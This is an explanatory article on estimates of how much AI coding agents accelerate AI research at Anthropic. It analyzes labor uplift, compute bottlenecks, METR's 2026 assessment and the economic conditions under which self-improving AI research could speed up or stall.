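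- **Barely useful code.** People now ask AI for things they would never have written by hand, such as a chart of how a project's tasks depend on one another.
- **Poor use of time.** The calculation assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but some may write more code because it has become fun.

Verbosity probably doesn't explain most of the increase. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, yet code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level to 8 times over the next two quarters. The uplift estimate of 2.83 also leaves out any speedup in the non-coding half of the work. If AI makes that half 1.3 times faster, the uplift rises to 3.22. Overall, Kwa guesses that coding agents give an uplift of about 2.5, which would make research about 1.7 times faster, though others at METR disagree with the analysis.

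The second step is less robust, because the answer changes a lot with the labor weight:

| Labor weight | R&D speedup from an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double R&D speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.1 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 3.5 times |
| 0.50 | 1.7 times | 4 times |
| 0.33 | 1.4 times | 8 times |
| 0.15 | 1.2 times | 102 times |

The last two weights come from spending shares, which probably understate the benefit of making everyone faster. But complementarity between labor and compute makes it harder to double research input by speeding up labor alone. With labor's weight at a third, the labor uplift needed rises from 8 times to 12 times if ρ is −0.2, and to about 25 times if ρ is −0.4.

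In April 2026, Anthropic had said that AI's effect was well short of doubling the pace of its progress. Kwa's result is compatible with this, since an uplift above 2 can go with an R&D speedup below 2. Kwa still finds the situation alarming, because a company that watches only for an AI-caused doubling can miss a large change in total research input. If compute rises eightfold over two years while uplift reaches 3.5, Greenblatt's exponents give 2.55 × 2, or 5.1 times the research input. (Kwa describes this as 5.1 times faster progress, but some of the gain would go to offsetting the fact that ideas get harder to find.)

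### Working backward from faster progress

By November, forecasters could also start from the pace of progress and infer the labor uplift behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

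Lifland and colleagues got their 1.7-fold speedup by crediting AI with 80% of that doubling on a log scale, which gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. The estimate therefore depends on how well METR separated AI's contribution from compute's. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but training compute isn't the same as experiment compute, and METR's reasons for the 80% figure are redacted.

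Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this gap matters. A company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. If labor and research compute rise by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain under Greenblatt's exponents. Applying that share to METR's 80% would make AI responsible for 44% of the acceleration, and Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half. One could credit AI with the extra compute too, since AI made it worth buying. That is fair when explaining past acceleration, but a forecast that holds chips fixed can count only labor's contribution.

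The November figure of 1.7 is also easy to misread, because an earlier estimate used the same number for research labor rather than the pace of AI progress. In August, Lifland and colleagues cited a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI had raised research labor by a factor of 1.7, which would make research only 1.3 times faster at a labor weight of 0.55. Speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 implies a much larger increase in research labor.

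Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the labor uplift needed to double overall AI progress. Progress comes from better software and more training compute, and s is software's usual share. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast for overall progress to double. That is 3 times if s is a half and 2.5 times if s is two thirds. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's part in the acceleration, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. With equal weights on labor and experiments, the labor uplift is the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9. Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

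The squaring comes entirely from the equal weights. A labor weight of 0.55 gives 3.5 to 7.4 instead, and a weight of a third gives 8 to 27. To compare more of the aggregates, take the 1.7-fold speedup and assume that software usually supplies half of progress. Software must then improve 2.4 times as fast, which requires the following labor uplift if experiment compute grows no faster than it otherwise would have:

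| Compute weight γ | Cobb-Douglas | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.8 times | 6.9 times | 9.3 times |
| 0.67 | 14 times | 27 times | 230 times |
| 0.85 | 340 times | impossible | impossible |

If the staff's figure of 12 is right, the top row fits easily, Cobb-Douglas with the running example's weights nearly fits, and the rest look wrong. But if the true uplift is closer to the fourfold uplift employees reported in April, nothing in the table fits, and extra experiment compute or easier ideas must account for the difference.

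Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly argues that labor has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without compute becoming a bottleneck, and that this rules out the strong bottleneck views some economists hold. His argument assumes that only labor growth has accelerated, which Tadepalli disputes. Davidson also thinks some of the speedup came from progress becoming easier, for example through gains from reinforcement learning. He changed his view of compute bottlenecks only slightly, because he had always thought a later bottleneck more plausible, and a doubling is weak evidence about what happens at 100 times the labor.

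### When the feedback sustains itself

The analysis so far has taken the increase in research labor, L, as given. But once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L grows in proportion to software efficiency, A. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how much research input, R, rises with L, because in the Jones equation the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β)·R^λ.

In the Cobb-Douglas case with K fixed, R grows as L^(1−γ), and therefore as A^(1−γ). The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ(1−γ) − β), which rises with A if λ(1 − γ) > β. Dividing by β, this condition becomes (1 − γ)·r > 1.

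When labor and compute are substitutes (σ > 1), the labor term of the CES function eventually becomes much larger than the compute term. R then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates if r > 1, whatever the weights on labor and compute.

**Complements.** When σ is below 1 and K is raw compute, R approaches its ceiling and stops growing. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(−β), which falls unless β is zero or negative. Progress accelerates indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find (β below zero). Otherwise it stalls in the sense that its growth rate falls toward zero, though A itself keeps rising. If β is 1, for instance, software efficiency gains the same absolute amount every year. (This case changes if K is algorithm-adjusted compute, since better software then also provides more experiments.)

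These are conditions for the long run. At any given moment, progress accelerates if labor's current elasticity multiplied by r is above 1, and that elasticity changes along the way unless the function is Cobb-Douglas. Two examples with λ at 1 show how misleading the long-run condition can be on its own:

- Suppose the inputs are substitutes with σ = 2, labor's weight is a third and r is 1.5. Progress slows at first, to 63% of its initial rate by the time software efficiency has risen 16-fold. Then it speeds up, but it doesn't regain its initial rate until efficiency has risen about 400-fold.
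- Suppose the inputs are complements with ρ = −0.2, the weights are equal and r is 3. Progress speeds up by a third before slowing down, and it stays above its initial rate until efficiency has risen nearly 1,400-fold.

Of the laboratories in the two examples, only the second would appear to be heading for an explosion.

Under Cobb-Douglas, the condition is that r times labor's weight exceeds 1. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of two thirds, which leaves one third for labor, so r would have to be above 3. Multiplying by one third reduces the central estimates of r that Chan and colleagues cite to between 0.4 and 0.63, which are below 1, like OpenAI's 0.32. The threshold for r falls to 2 with equal weights and to 1.8 with Greenblatt's labor weight of 0.55.

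Multiplying r by labor's weight is right if r measures the response to all research inputs together, but some published values already include that weight. Davidson and Houlden's paper for Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, and defines r as λ(1 − γ)/β in the notation used here. Multiplying the 1.2 by a third would count the compute bottleneck twice. In Ho and Whitfill's terms, a response of 1.2 corresponds to an r of 3.6 if labor's weight is a third and 2.4 if the weights are equal. Davidson and Houlden therefore disagree with Ho and Whitfill by a factor of nearly four about the response to labor alone, though both pairs use Cobb-Douglas.

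### How large the first jump could be

Even if the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, full automation brings a one-time jump in labor. Davidson and Houlden assume AI replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies labor by 900. They estimate that software progress would then be 2 to 32 times faster than from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.

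The range combines several kinds of evidence, most of which point higher than 8:

| Evidence | Speedup in software progress |
|---|---|
| Five AI researchers, asked for the total effect | 10 times |
| The same five, asked about each source of speedup separately | 28 times |
| Interviews about working with ten times less compute | 21 times |
| *AI 2027* scenario's estimate for an AI that codes as well as the best humans | 5 times |

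The first two rows are geometric means, converted from estimates for AI progress as a whole. The same people gave an answer nearly three times as large when the question was split into parts, which suggests that such estimates are rough. The third row comes from researchers who thought their progress would be 40% slower with a tenth of the compute. Taken literally, this implies a compute weight of only 0.22, far below compute's share of laboratory spending.

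A plain Cobb-Douglas function gives a speedup of 9.7 if labor's weight is a third and 30 if labor and compute have equal weights. Davidson and Houlden's median therefore fits a labor weight of just under a third if copies count as much as speed, or about 0.4 if the 30 copies are equivalent to only √30 (about 5.5) researchers.

A jump of 8 is also compatible with complements, and this matters for what comes next. With equal weights, the same 900-fold surge gives:

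| Function | Rise in R | Labor's elasticity afterwards | r needed for further acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas | 30 times | 0.50 | above 2 |
| CES, ρ = −0.2 | 10 times | 0.20 | above 4.9 |
| CES, ρ = −0.4 | 4.8 times | 0.06 | above 16 |

Davidson and Houlden choose the initial speedup partly from surveys, then use Cobb-Douglas to simulate what follows. Someone who expects an initial speedup of only 5 or 10 times because experiments will be scarce should also expect little acceleration afterwards, since that speedup already includes much of what labor can add. The simulations don't include this link. They give a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

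A large initial speedup can still matter a great deal when the feedback is too weak to sustain it. Davidson and Houlden assume that software efficiency doubled every three months before automation, so an eightfold speedup makes the first doubling take 11 days. With Ho and Whitfill's response of 0.32, a labor weight of a third and λ at 1, each doubling takes 1.63 times as long as the one before. The first five doublings still take only a little over six months, compared with fifteen at the old pace. The sixth takes more than four months, which is slower than before automation.

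That calculation keeps the number of chips constant. If the number keeps growing, the new chips also run more AI researchers, who improve the software and so raise the value of the chips again. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, even if that progress never accelerates on its own.

### Getting more from each experiment

The usual reply to the compute limit is that abundant AI labor would get more out of each experiment, for instance by choosing more carefully which ones to run.

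In the index, such gains act like extra compute. If AI researchers can skip half of the experiments without learning less, the effect is the same as doubling the number of chips. In the running example, that multiplies R by 1.59 on top of the direct effect of more labor. When labor and compute are complements, it also doubles the ceiling, for example from 5.7 to 11.4.

A single improvement like this only moves the ceiling. To keep progress accelerating, the laboratory has to go on finding ways to need fewer experiments. Suppose the value of an average experiment grows as A^m. Under Cobb-Douglas, R then grows as A^((1−γ) + γm), and the condition becomes

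[(1 − γ) + γ·m]·r > 1

In the running example with r at 1.5, progress accelerates if m is above 0.5, so if software became a hundred times as efficient, each experiment would have to become more than ten times as valuable. With r at 0.96, m has to be above 1, so experiments would have to gain value slightly faster than software improves. If labor and compute are complements, R eventually grows no faster than A^m (when m is below 1), and the condition for acceleration is m·r > 1. In the AI Futures Model, research taste gets around the ceiling in the same way.

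Nobody has measured m over a large range. A laboratory can save compute by stopping an unpromising run early or fixing a bug before it wastes a week of chip time, but these gains run out once little waste is left. Better predictions of which ideas will work could save more, although researchers would need results from new kinds of models to know whether their predictions still held.

Some algorithms also help only in larger training runs, which a laboratory with fixed chips can't carry out. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this weakens the case for acceleration, but thinks the effect is small. AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it grows only 1.4-fold in three months, so little of the progress measured over that period can come from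 the larger scale. This reasoning applies to companies' internal figures, but not to measurements that compare algorithms many years apart. Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

### Limits on parallel work

All of these replies concern a shortage of experiments, but research could also hit a limit when both labor and compute are plentiful. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) contrasts research with ordinary production. A company that doubles all its inputs can make twice as much of the same product, but a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra research input helps only if researchers can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

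The exponent λ in the Jones equation makes extra effort less valuable, but it doesn't limit how fast progress can go. With λ at 0.5, a million times the research input still makes progress 1,000 times faster. Trammell finds this implausible. Today's engineers can't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them join, because they have to find, make and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

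For AI research, Trammell names two reasons why extra input stops helping:

- **Serial depth.** A training run consists partly of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run takes faster chips or some other technical advance.
- **Coordination.** A million AI researchers have to come up with different plans, learn from one another's results and merge their work.

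Trammell's model therefore adds parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let many researchers work at once, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents. Effective research input is then the smaller of R and P, where P is the amount that the current parallelization technology can absorb.

Suppose that in the running example P, the limit on parallel work, is five times today's research input. With chips fixed, ten times the labor raises R only 2.2 times, so the limit has no effect. R doesn't reach the limit until labor has risen 125-fold. But if the laboratory also gets ten times the chips, R rises tenfold and half of that is wasted. The limit therefore matters most to people who don't expect compute to be a bottleneck.

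It also adds a condition for self-sustaining progress. In the simplest model, R grows in proportion to A, and acceleration requires r to be above 1. If P grows as A^φ, Trammell's three cases work out as follows in the Jones equation:

| Growth of parallelization technology | Condition | With r at 1.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research input | φ ≥ 1 | φ ≥ 1 | Acceleration as in the usual model |
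| Slower than research input, but fast enough | 1/r < φ < 1 | φ between 0.67 and 1 | Slower acceleration |
| Only enough for steady growth | φ = 1/r | φ = 0.67 | A constant growth rate |

Past data on r can't distinguish these cases. Trammell thinks a lack of research input has usually been the tighter limit, so P has had little effect on the historical record. Progress doesn't accelerate in any of the three cases if r is below 1, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees acceleration.

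AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without months of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time rise in P. But copies that think alike tend to make the same mistakes, and today's models are less varied than a human team of the same size. Faster or smarter researchers would avoid some of the coordination problem. This is one reason Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes, rather than to having ten times as many researchers.

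Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. The group size at which extra agents start to duplicate one another's work would show where the limit lies, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that limit moves. Larger groups would also need more chips for their experiments. If 1,000 agents shared chips meant for ten, they might stop making progress for lack of compute, and the test would measure the effect of scarce compute instead of duplicated work.
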